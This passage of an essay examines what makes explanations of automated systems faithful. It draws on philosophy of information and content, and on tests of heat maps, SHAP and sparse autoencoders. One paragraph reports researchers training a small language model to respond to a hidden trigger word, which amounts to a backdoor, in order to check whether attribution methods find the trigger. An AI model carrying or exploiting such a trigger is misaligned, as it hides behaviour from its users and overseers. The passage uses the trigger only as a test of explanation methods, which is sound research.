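On one of those 40 evenings, the notice still carries 2.03 bits about an accident, since the measure does not depend on what happened that evening. But it reduces the probability of the truth, which is that something else caused the reroute, from 0.8 to 0.18, so it carries about −2.14 bits about what really happened. Under the probabilistic theory, a false notice can therefore be described as misleading even though it still carries information.

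A driver cannot judge from the number of bits whether to believe a notice. Suppose a software fault causes one reroute in a thousand, and a "fault" notice follows every such reroute and 1% of the others. The notice raises the probability of a fault from 0.001 to 0.09, a gain of about 6.5 bits. That is three times as much as the accident notice carries, but a driver who believed these notices would be wrong ten times out of eleven. They would still be useful to an engineer as a reason to look further.

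### Strictness and truth

Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, argues that philosophers who gave up the requirement of truth had confused different problems with Dretske's theory. If the theory is too strict, in Baker's view, that is because it requires a lawful connection between the signal and what the signal is about, not because it requires truth. Baker defends both requirements.

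Certainty guarantees truth, but we can require information to be true without requiring the signal to make it certain. We could say that a notice carries the information that there was an accident if it makes an accident more probable and there was one. By this standard, which is neither Dretske's nor Scarantino's, the 180 correct notices carry the information and the 40 false ones do not. So we do not have to accept information about things that never happened just because real signals are imperfect.

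Scarantino and Piccinini have another reason for denying that information must be true, and Baker's distinction does not remove it. An animal that runs from a harmless sound has received the same kind of signal as one that runs from a predator, and we explain both responses in the same way. If only one of them received information, then information does not explain the running. Someone who thinks information must be true can accept that conclusion. Two people may act on the same belief when only one of them knows it to be true, and we still take knowledge to require truth.

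Baker also identifies a problem that no theory of natural information can solve alone, which is how to choose a reference class (the set of cases over which we calculate a probability). Suppose all 40 false notices come from reroutes near one tunnel, where reception is poor, and the equipment cannot produce a false notice anywhere else.

| Reroutes | Number | Accident notices, true | Accident notices, false | Probability of an accident given the notice |
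|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the tunnel | 100 | 18 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Elsewhere | 900 | 162 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 40 | 0.82 |

When a driver far from the tunnel sees the notice, it meets Dretske's standard if we count only reroutes away from the tunnel, but not if we count all reroutes. Scarantino's measure also depends on which reroutes we count, because it gives a different number of bits for each row. Both theories let us choose by specifying background conditions, but neither determines which conditions are right. Anyone who reports how often an explanation method is correct must also choose which cases to count. A figure for all cases may be much too high for some people and too low for others.

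Reference classes also make it doubtful that a single notice can carry probabilistic information. Kraemer (2015), in *Natural probabilistic information*, agrees that much of the interesting information in natural signs is probabilistic, such as that there is probably a fire. But putting "there is probably a fire" into Dretske's definition requires the probability of a probability, which Kraemer finds implausible. He concludes that only sequences of signs, not individual signs, carry this information. On that view, a year's worth of notices carries information about how often accidents cause reroutes when a notice appears, but tonight's notice carries none of it.

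### What an unreliable explainer gives

Suppose a manufacturer must choose between the accident notice and a worse version. The worse version also appears after 90% of the reroutes that accidents cause, but it appears after 40% of the others. The probability of an accident given the worse notice is 0.36, a gain of about 0.85 bits. On Dretske's definition, neither version carries the information that there was an accident, and neither does an accident symbol that appears at every reroute. On the probabilistic theory, the original notice carries 2.03 bits, the worse version 0.85 and the symbol 0, so the three can be ranked. Dretske's definition is therefore not much help in choosing between methods when all of them make some errors.

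A defender of Dretske could accept the ranking but deny that it ranks information. The manufacturer needs only the probabilities. Manzotti (2025), in *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability*, goes further and argues that information is just a convenient way of describing probabilities. If he is right, the manufacturer loses nothing by leaving out the word "information".

Bohlender and Köhl can't easily leave out the question of whether information has to be true, because they use information to define a faithful explanation. With Dretske's notion, the accident notice is unfaithful every evening, even when an accident did cause the reroute. With the probabilistic notion, it carries information about the cause every evening. But they also require an explanation's content to match the information it carries, and the notice reads "accident" when it carries only the information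 that there was *probably* an accident. The manufacturer could correct this by changing the wording to "probably an accident". The new notice would state no more than the evidence supports, and it would not be false just because the cause was something else.

The rewording does not help with the 40 evenings themselves. Dretske, and Cohen and Meskin, would say that a false notice did not carry the information that there was an accident, although it may have carried other information. For example, an engineer who knows every error that can set off the notice could learn from it that either an accident or one of those errors had occurred. Scarantino and Piccinini would agree that a false notice did not carry the information that there was an accident, but would add that it carried information about one.

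The probabilistic notion is more useful to a manufacturer testing a method over thousands of cases, since it shows how closely the explanations vary with the system's reasons. But a customer who wants to contest a refusal is asking about one decision. If the explanation she receives is false, she has been misled about that decision, and it doesn't help her that the same method is right for 82% of other people.

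## What fixes the content of an explanation, so that it can be wrong

A notice that reads "probably an accident" gets its content from English. But many explanations of automated systems consist of symbols, bars or patches of colour, and it is harder to say what these mean.

A navigation system might show an uncaptioned orange triangle when it routes a driver off the freeway. Accidents trigger the triangle, and sometimes roadworks do too. If the triangle means "accident", it is false whenever roadworks triggered it, but if it means "accident or roadworks", it is true every time.

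On the simplest theory of content, a representation means whatever causes it. The triangle would then mean "accident or roadworks", and if a short circuit ever lit it up, it would mean "accident, roadworks or short circuit". It could never be false, because the cause of each apparent error would become part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. If her thought means whatever causes such thoughts, it means "dog or fox" and she has made no mistake.

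Some causes of a thought or signal don't belong in its content, even when no error occurs. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of a dog when there isn't one around. A salesman may switch on the triangle to demonstrate it in a showroom, but that does not make it mean "accident or demonstration".

### Why frequencies are not enough

Perhaps the triangle means "accident" because accidents trigger it more reliably than anything else does. Artiga and Sebastián examine several theories of this kind. In Marius Usher's version, a state R represents S if and only if

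P(R | S) > P(R | S′) and P(S | R) > P(S | R′)

for every other thing S′ that R might represent and every other representation R′. In words, S is more likely than anything else to trigger R, and R is a better sign of S than any other representation is. If the triangle follows 90% of accidents and 10% of roadworks, it satisfies the first condition for "accident". It can then be false when roadworks trigger it.

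Artiga and Sebastián object that Usher's account allows for some errors but not others. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so predators leave them alone. Suppose a predator's brain state makes it avoid an insect, and occurs in response to 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies. If 60% of these insects are droneflies, 60% of the state's occurrences are mistakes. But Usher's first condition rules out "bee" as the content, because bees are no more likely than droneflies to trigger the state. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state must mean something like "bee", since otherwise we could not explain why the predator refuses harmless food.

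The triangle has the same problem if roadworks trigger it as often as accidents do. On Usher's theory it then does not mean "accident", even if its makers designed it to report accidents. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober consider 8 basic theories that rely only on probabilities and causes, and 240 hybrids of them. They also require a theory to pick out the right link in the chain of causes leading to a representation. Artiga and Sebastián suggest supplementing probabilities with functions, or replacing them altogether.

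### The function of indicating

A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. A diseased heart still has that function. In work from 1986 and 1988, Dretske used this idea to explain how a representation can be wrong. He proposed that a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating, in his strict sense of carrying information. A state misrepresents when it fails to perform this function.

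Suppose that engineers tried out the triangle for a year and kept it because only accidents triggered it. The broadcaster then changed the format of its roadworks messages, and some of them began to trigger the triangle. On Dretske's theory, the triangle still has the function of indicating accidents, so it is false when a roadworks message triggers it.

Fodor objected that a training period cannot settle the content. If a roadworks message in the new format had arrived during the trial, it would have triggered the triangle then too. We could therefore say that the triangle acquired the function of indicating accidents or roadworks. For the triangle, we can answer that the engineers wanted it to indicate accidents. Dretske could not give this answer about thoughts in general, because wanting something is itself a mental state with content, which his theory is supposed to explain. But a notice,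 like a stop sign, can get its content from people who already have thoughts. The disjunction problem is therefore easier to solve for a notice, provided somebody decided what it should mean.

Dretske was more worried about a different ambiguity. Some bacteria that cannot live in oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards oxygen-free mud on the ocean floor. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly.

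The triangle could likewise mean "there is an accident" or "the system has received an accident message". When a hoaxer reports an accident that never happened, the first reading is false and the second is true. Only the second gives the system's reason for leaving the freeway.

### Errors that depend on successes

Fodor's own solution uses causal laws instead of functions. A representation means X if it is a law that Xs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round. For example, foxes cause thoughts of dogs because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs did not cause such thoughts, foxes would not either, but dogs would still cause them if everyone learned to recognize foxes.

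Whether the triangle passes this test depends on the program behind it. One program might compare each message with a stored pattern for accident messages, which some roadworks messages resemble. If we delete the pattern, neither kind of message triggers the triangle. If we make the comparison stricter, we can stop roadworks messages from triggering the triangle while accident messages still do. With this program, the triangle means "accident", so it is false when roadworks trigger it.

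Another program might have separate rules for accidents and roadworks. We can delete either rule without affecting the other, so roadworks would trigger the triangle even if accidents did not. On Fodor's theory, the triangle then means "accident or roadworks". This is true even if the programmer copied the second rule from the first, because an error, for Fodor, must depend on the correct use now and not just in the past. He added this requirement because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivating at the bell did not mean "food".

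It seems odd that a driver would have to read the code to know what the triangle means. Another difficulty, raised by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that electrodes could probably produce any brain state directly, whether or not dogs or anything else normally cause it. Such causes do not depend on the normal ones, so hardly any brain state would satisfy Fodor's conditions. A short circuit that lights the triangle without involving the program raises the same problem.

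### Consumers and producers

Ruth Millikan looks at how a representation benefits its users, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Millikan takes the content to be the condition that had to hold in the past for the consumers' response to help them in the way that explains why they still respond like this. Diving helped when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave.

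Karen Neander looks instead at what the producer responds to. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is often food. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that makes it snap means "frog food", because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. On Neander's theory, it means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's eyes cannot respond to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for doing so.

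These two theories can disagree about the triangle. Suppose drivers leave the freeway when they see the triangle, and keep doing so because it saves them time, which it does only when the freeway is slow. The program responds to reports of accidents, which is why its designers kept it, but it has no access to the speed of traffic. The table compares the theories, assuming for Fodor's that the program uses a single stored pattern.

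| This evening | "Accident" (Dretske, Fodor, Neander) | "The freeway is slow" (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|
| An accident and slow traffic | True | True |
| Roadworks and slow traffic | False | True |
| An accident, but traffic moving freely | True | False |

Neander's theory can also explain why the triangle means "accident" and not "accident message". The designers wanted the program to respond to messages in order to respond to accidents, not the other way round. But the theory applies only to perception and would not work for a notice such as "heavy traffic expected at six", because traffic at six cannot cause a notice at five.

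Millikan's theory has the opposite weakness. Leaving the freeway saves time only if the other road is clear, so the triangle might have to mean "the freeway is slow and the other road is clear". Critics raise the same objection using the frog, which benefits from a fly only if the fly is not infected and no crow is waiting nearby.

Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to argue that Millikan's theory can give the wrong content. Kimus enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, and natural selection favours them for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red produces in them means that there are fewer predators in that direction. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators to see a red flag, and it might not recognize a predator in front of it. Pietroski concludes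 that the state means "red". Millikan accepts that her theory gives it a different meaning, and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines parts of both approaches. Roughly, a state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation explains how the system succeeds at its task. We therefore have to know what the triangle is for before we can say what it means. Its correlation with slow traffic matters more if its task is to save drivers time, while its correlation with accidents matters more if its task is to help breakdown crews find damaged cars.

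### The designer and the reader

Animal brains have no designer, but an explanation usually has both a designer and a reader. Bohlender and Köhl note that a string of bits can represent many different things, depending on what produces it, reads it or computes with it. They hold that an explanation represents whatever representative members of its target group take it to represent. Like Millikan, they think the consumer, here the reader, determines the content, but they consider how readers process the explanation now rather than how they benefited from it in the past.

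Müller similarly treats symbols as representing something for a person or group. He asks whether instruments do too, or whether a thermometer represents the temperature regardless of who uses it. In some thermometers, the height of the mercury depends slightly on air pressure as well as temperature, so someone could in principle use one to measure pressure. If she got the pressure wrong, we would hardly blame the manufacturer.

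The designer and the reader of the triangle may also disagree about what it means. Suppose the designer uses it to mean "accident message received", and drivers take it to mean "accident ahead". On the evening of the hoax, it is true on the designer's reading but false on the drivers'. If the designer's reading counts, she can defend almost any misleading display by defining it cautiously in the manual. But even a careful designer can make a false claim she never intended if the readers' interpretation counts instead.

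Bohlender and Köhl's answer also makes it impossible for the whole target group to misread an explanation. A single driver can misread the triangle by interpreting it differently from representative drivers. But if representative drivers all assume that a larger triangle means a worse accident, when the designer only adjusted its size to fit the screen, then under this rule the size represents how bad the accident is, and is often wrong. That result is useful for testing whether the display misleads people, but it does not establish whether the program made an error. If half of the representative drivers read the size one way and half another, the rule does not give the triangle a single content.

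A caption such as "Accident message received at 17:40" would solve most of these problems, because drivers and designers both know English. Established conventions, like those for reading maps, have the same effect. Newer displays of what happens inside a learned system often follow no convention that ordinary readers know.

### Evidence and what people take it to show

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, divide an explanation into two parts. The evidence is objective information taken from the model, such as some of its internal values. The interpretation is the meaning that people give to the evidence. In symbols,

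e = ξ(x, ŷ, M) and E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

where M is the model, x its input and ŷ its output. The method ξ extracts the evidence e, and the interpretation g turns it into the explanation E. Rizzo and colleagues hold that evidence has no meaning of its own, so they apply the question of faithfulness to the interpretation. They treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about what the evidence does in the model, which researchers can test.

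Rizzo and colleagues give the example of attention, a mechanism in many language-processing networks. At one step, the network multiplies its representation of each word by a number, called an attention weight, and adds up the results. Researchers can read off these weights exactly, and many took a word's weight to show how important the word was to the output. The weights were correct, but Rizzo and colleagues report that later research disproved this interpretation.

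The same can happen with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image according to some measure of their effect on the output. A simple kind uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the image changed very slightly. Rizzo and colleagues mention a program that distinguishes zebras from salmon. It might do this by looking for stripes and gills, or by looking for savannas and rivers. Suppose that it looks only for stripes, and gives each picture a zebra score of

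score = min(1, 2s)

where s runs from 0 for no stripes to 1 for stripes everywhere. In one picture, s is 0.8. Twice 0.8 is 1.6, so the score has reached its maximum of 1. A slight change in s would leave it there, so the gradient is zero and the heat map shows the stripes as unimportant. But without any stripes, the score would have been 0. The map reports the gradient correctly, but a reader who takes it to show the program's reasons will conclude that the stripes did not matter, when they were the only thing that did.

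More elaborate heat maps avoid some of these problems. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late stage of the network to estimate which regions of an image most influenced the output. Its designers tested this interpretation by covering parts of images and checking whether the output changed as the map predicted. Even a map that passes this test shows only where the important regions are. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the program may have responded to the stripes, the outline or the colour.

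Rizzo and colleagues think people often choose an interpretation by treating the model as if it had intentions, because that is how they explain one another's behaviour. The word "attention" probably encourages this. An interpretation reached this way may be plausible without being faithful.

They also suggest a way to score an explanation's faithfulness. For each step of the model that the evidence concerns, they multiply the faithfulness of the interpretation, φ, by a number ε for how much of the model the evidence covers, and add up the results:

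Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

This formula, which is only an example, can give a less faithful interpretation a higher score if its evidence covers more of the model. A completely faithful interpretation (φ = 1) of evidence that covers a tenth of the model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while an interpretation with φ = 0.4 whose evidence covers half the model scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A reader who wants to know whether an explanation is right therefore needs separate numbers for coverage and faithfulness.

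### Whether a system has reasons

People usually explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and desires. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can often explain automated decisions in the same way. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win. In Zerilli's view, such an explanation need not describe the system's internal calculations, and is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour.

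Zerilli's main argument compares machines with people. If a council bans tall buildings, citizens want to know what considerations persuaded its members, and they don't ask for brain scans. When a machine takes over an official's job, he thinks it should normally meet the same standard. His example is a network that assesses prisoners for parole. If we knew that it "believes" that prisoners over 21 with very serious offences are dangerous, we could predict many of its scores. If it "believed" that Hispanic prisoners were dangerous, a prisoner could challenge his score on that ground.

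Zerilli thinks we may attribute a belief to the network if doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. He does not claim that the network has beliefs like ours. Fodor thought that beliefs are real internal states. If we use "belief" in Fodor's sense, the explanation also implies that the network contains such a state, so it could be false even if every prediction came true.

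Prediction is also a weak test of what a system relied on, since the surrogate that cited home ownership predicted most of a lender's decisions but gave the wrong reason for them. Zerilli requires predictions about unfamiliar cases, which could expose such a surrogate. But he asks only that an explanation predict much better than chance, and no worse than officials' explanations predict their own decisions. He concedes that it may be impossible to measure how accurate officials' explanations are.

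Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's proposal. He considers two views of explanation by reasons. On the first, reasons depend on causes or dispositions in the decision-maker, and Graff thinks it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to regarding something as a reason. On the second, the explanation has to show the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective, so whoever gives it should be able to answer questions about why the decision-maker thought a consideration *ought* to count. Graff concludes that current explanation methods fit neither view. He recommends treating their results as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, because talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also challenges the comparison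 with people, arguing that human and automated decisions are not equally opaque.

Suppose a prisoner learns that his previous arrests raised his score. He might ask why they should count when none of them led to a conviction. A parole officer could defend the practice or admit that it was unfair. The network cannot answer, although its designers may be able to. This supports Graff's view that the method has not given the network's reason in the ordinary sense. But Zerilli is right that the prisoner may already know enough to challenge the score. Graff and Zerilli can both accept that the arrests raised the score, which researchers can test by changing the number of arrests in the network's input.

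An explanation that shows a bar labelled "Arrests: +12" could be making any of the following claims.

| What the bar might mean | When it would be false |
|---|---|
| The explanation method calculated a value of 12 for arrests | The display shows a different number from the one the method calculated |
| With no arrests, and everything else the same, the score would have been 12 points lower | Rerunning the network without the arrests gives a different change |
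| The network used the number of arrests | It used only the number of court appearances, which tends to rise with arrests |
| The network regarded the arrests as a reason for a higher score | It has no attitude about what should count, as Graff's argument suggests |

The first claim can be true when the other three are false. Nobody can judge whether the bar is accurate until its designer says which claim it represents. Even then, the bar will mislead the prisoner unless he understands it the same way.

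## Whether computed explanations depend on the system they describe

A bar such as "Arrests: +12" may depend very little on the network that scored the prisoner, even though it is calculated from that network. A program can take in a whole network and make almost no use of it. The bar might then show +12 however the network had treated arrests, just as the navigation system's stock notice appeared at every detour.

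We can test whether a computed explanation depends on the network by changing the network, computing the explanation again and comparing the two results. In most other cases, we can only guess what would have happened if things had been different.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heat maps. In one version, they replaced a trained network's weights, the values adjusted during training, with random numbers, working back from the output one layer at a time until the whole network was random. After each step, they compared the new heat map for a picture with the original. A random network cannot recognize a bird, so if the original map shows what made the trained network recognize one, the map should change a great deal as the weights are randomized.

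In the other version, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorize which label went with which picture, so it got more than 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map does not depend on what the properly trained network learned about how pictures relate to their labels. They compare this to an explanation of medical scans that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

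Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

Some of the heat maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained network. The outline of a bird carries information about the photograph, but someone who expects the network to have relied on the bird may mistake it for information about the network.

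The results were harder to read for methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, and for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of pictures between a blank one and the original. After the scrambling, people could still make out the bird in these maps because the picture itself is part of the calculation. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradients are pure noise. But the signs, which mark whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original ones, so the map had lost its information about the network even though people could still recognize the picture.

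### What a pass or a failure is worth

Integrated gradients can pass or fail depending on whether the comparison keeps those signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that other researchers kept the signs and found that the method passed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a more general problem. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit on an empty background. Even a random network may respond more to the strokes than to the background, so its correct map could look much like the correct map for the trained network. The similarity would then come from the choice of pictures and would not count against the method.

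To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the heat maps of a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a heat map should depend on the network, but suspect that the test is too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

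Binder and colleagues show that a worthless map can pass the scrambling test. They prove that a common measure of similarity between two maps gives very low scores when the maps are random noise. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random pattern of dots each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to scrambling, even though the dots would have changed without it. This problem can affect real methods, because some rely on random sampling. Martens and colleagues describe running SHAP twice on the same decision and getting two different sets of important features. A fair test has to compare the change after scrambling with the change from rerunning the method on the same network.

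A good map can also fail the randomization test. In many networks, signals can bypass a layer, so randomizing that layer may change the output very little, and a faithful map should then change very little too. Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring patches of the pictures and measuring the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking on the randomization test.

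These objections leave the basic requirement in place but make it more precise. An explanation has to change when we change what it describes. Scrambling the weights is a crude way to do this because we don't know exactly what it changes.

### Good scores for random networks

Researchers have since applied the same test to a newer method for studying language models. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal activity into thousands of components, few of which are active at once. Another language model then describes what each component responds to, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the component is active.

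*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares scores for descriptions of components in trained language models and in copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, so a high score is weak evidence that a description concerns anything the model has learned. Descriptions of the random models can still be accurate, because the components in those models tended to respond to one particular word or a few. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which may mean that they represented something more abstract.

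Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They worked just as well for editing the model's behaviour, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis at the time still found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against other hypotheses about how the system works.

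### Planting a mechanism

Scrambling tests compare one explanation with another. To find out whether an explanation is right, we have to compare it with the system it describes, which we can do only if we already know how that system works.

There are several ways to make a system whose workings are known in advance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes adding a mark to some pictures and reassigning labels so that a network can predict the labels well only by using the mark. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions translating a simple program into the weights of a network, which then carries out exactly that program.

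In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand. When a network only multiplied each feature by a number and added up the results, all the explanation methods tested were almost perfect. The methods did worse when one feature could cancel another's effect. In a medical system, for example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. For networks with this kind of cancelling, the average squared error was 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. Integrated gradients was inaccurate because the cancelling pushed the gradients inside the network to zero.

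They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A correct explanation of that response should point to the trigger. The table shows how well five methods did this, and higher scores are better. The second column is for a version of the model trained to respond to the trigger more reliably.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
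|---|---|---|
| Ablation (blank out one part of the prompt at a time) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues think LIME and KernelSHAP suffered because they fit linear models to behaviour that is far from linear. Integrated gradients has to pass gradually from a blank to a word, but there is nothing halfway between them. The low scores in the first column may mean that the methods failed, or that the model relied on the trigger less consistently than its makers intended.

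The tests also uncovered a problem in a popular software library. Its version of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on one type of network, where it should have had none. The library had departed from the method's original design, and following that design brought the error down to zero. Without a test on a network with known workings, a user could easily have blamed the network for the strange results.

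A further experiment, by Lee and colleagues, tested this dependence directly. They trained networks to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background did not predict the shape, integrated gradients placed about 95% of its attribution on the shape itself. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the networks learned to use the background, so the share placed on the shape should have fallen, and it did, to 53%.

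### Who decides the right answer

Even with a planted mechanism, someone has to turn it into a correct set of scores. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this by intervention. They use artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as wings and a beak. The importance of a part S is the amount by which the network's output falls when they remove it:

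g = f(x) − f(x without S)

The researchers include birds with missing parts in the training pictures so that the network is used to them. They also extend the idea to tables of figures and measurements over time. One of their networks got barely two thirds of its answers right, but the test was still valid because a correct explanation has to describe what the network did, including its mistakes. They tested nine widely used methods and report significant limitations.

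But removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a fraud flag or high debts, and an applicant has both. She would still be refused if only the flag were removed or only her debts were lowered, so this formula gives neither any importance, although together they were the whole reason for the refusal.

The size of the change also matters. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by one step out of a hundred, while several of the methods they test compare the feature's actual value with zero. An applicant whose income is far above the lender's minimum would still be approved with slightly less income, but refused with none. A method that attributes her approval to her income is right about the comparison with zero, but would score badly in a test that lowers her income only slightly.

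### A Shapley value worked out

Shapley values deal with the case of the flag and the debts by considering each feature together with every combination of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a payment among people who had earned it together. SHAP and similar methods treat the features as the people and the system's output as the payment.

Let v(S) be the output we should expect when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the share of feature i is

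φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This amounts to adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change in output when i arrives. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the definition of absence as one of several mathematical choices hidden inside attribution methods. Two common definitions can give different results.

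Suppose a lender's system reads only whether an applicant's debts are low. It outputs 1 (approve) if they are and 0 if they are not. Each applicant has a 50% chance of having low debts, and in the lender's records everyone with low debts owns a home and everyone else rents. The first feature is low debts and the second is home ownership. We want to explain why the system approved a homeowner with low debts.

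The conditional version is the output we should expect if we *learned* only some of the features. If we learn that someone owns a home, we can infer that she has low debts, so we should expect an output of 1. The interventional version *sets* the chosen features and draws the others at random from the records, ignoring any correlation between the two groups. If we set home ownership and draw the debts at random, the system approves half the time.

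| Features present | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low debts | 1 | 1 |
| Home ownership | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, the share of low debts is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The share of home ownership is the same, since the two features are interchangeable in that column. In the interventional version, the share of low debts is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the share of home ownership is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

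Giving home ownership 0.25 is a mistake if the figure is supposed to show what the system read, because the system never read home ownership. But the figure is correct if it is supposed to show how much each feature reveals about the decision, since in these records home ownership carries as much information about the decision as low debts do.

People can want either. Martens and colleagues distinguish an applicant who asks why the system denied her credit from one who asks why she is not creditworthy. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, draw a similar distinction for scientists, who may use an explanation method to study a model or to find patterns in the world that the model has picked up. They add that scientists should test what they find, as they would any other explanation. The figure of 0.25 could suggest a pattern worth investigating, but it does not show that owning a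 home makes anyone creditworthy.

We can also apply the dependence test to the two versions. Suppose the lender replaces its system with one that reads only home ownership. The new system makes the same decision about everyone in the records, so the numbers in the conditional column don't change and each feature still gets 0.25. The interventional shares swap, so home ownership now gets 0.5 and the other feature gets 0. The conditional version therefore depends on the system's decisions but not on which of the two features the system reads. It would still pass a cruder test, because both its shares would fall to zero if we replaced the system with one that approved everyone.

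### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that no single method was best under all conditions on a benchmark of tabular data.

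Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ even when both are faithful. Programs said to calculate the same Shapley values may also define them differently, and users often leave settings at values they don't understand. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed. The conditional and interventional shares for home ownership differ, but both are correct because they answer different questions. But if two methods are both supposed to show what the system read and they give different answers, at least one is wrong. People can also manipulate explanations.

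Some limits apply however carefully anyone chooses the settings. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) consider methods with two properties that sound desirable. The first is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the system's output and its output for some reference input. The second is linearity, meaning that if we add two models together, their scores add up too. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. They prove that for moderately flexible models, including neural networks, using such a method's scores to infer how the model behaves may be no better than random guessing.

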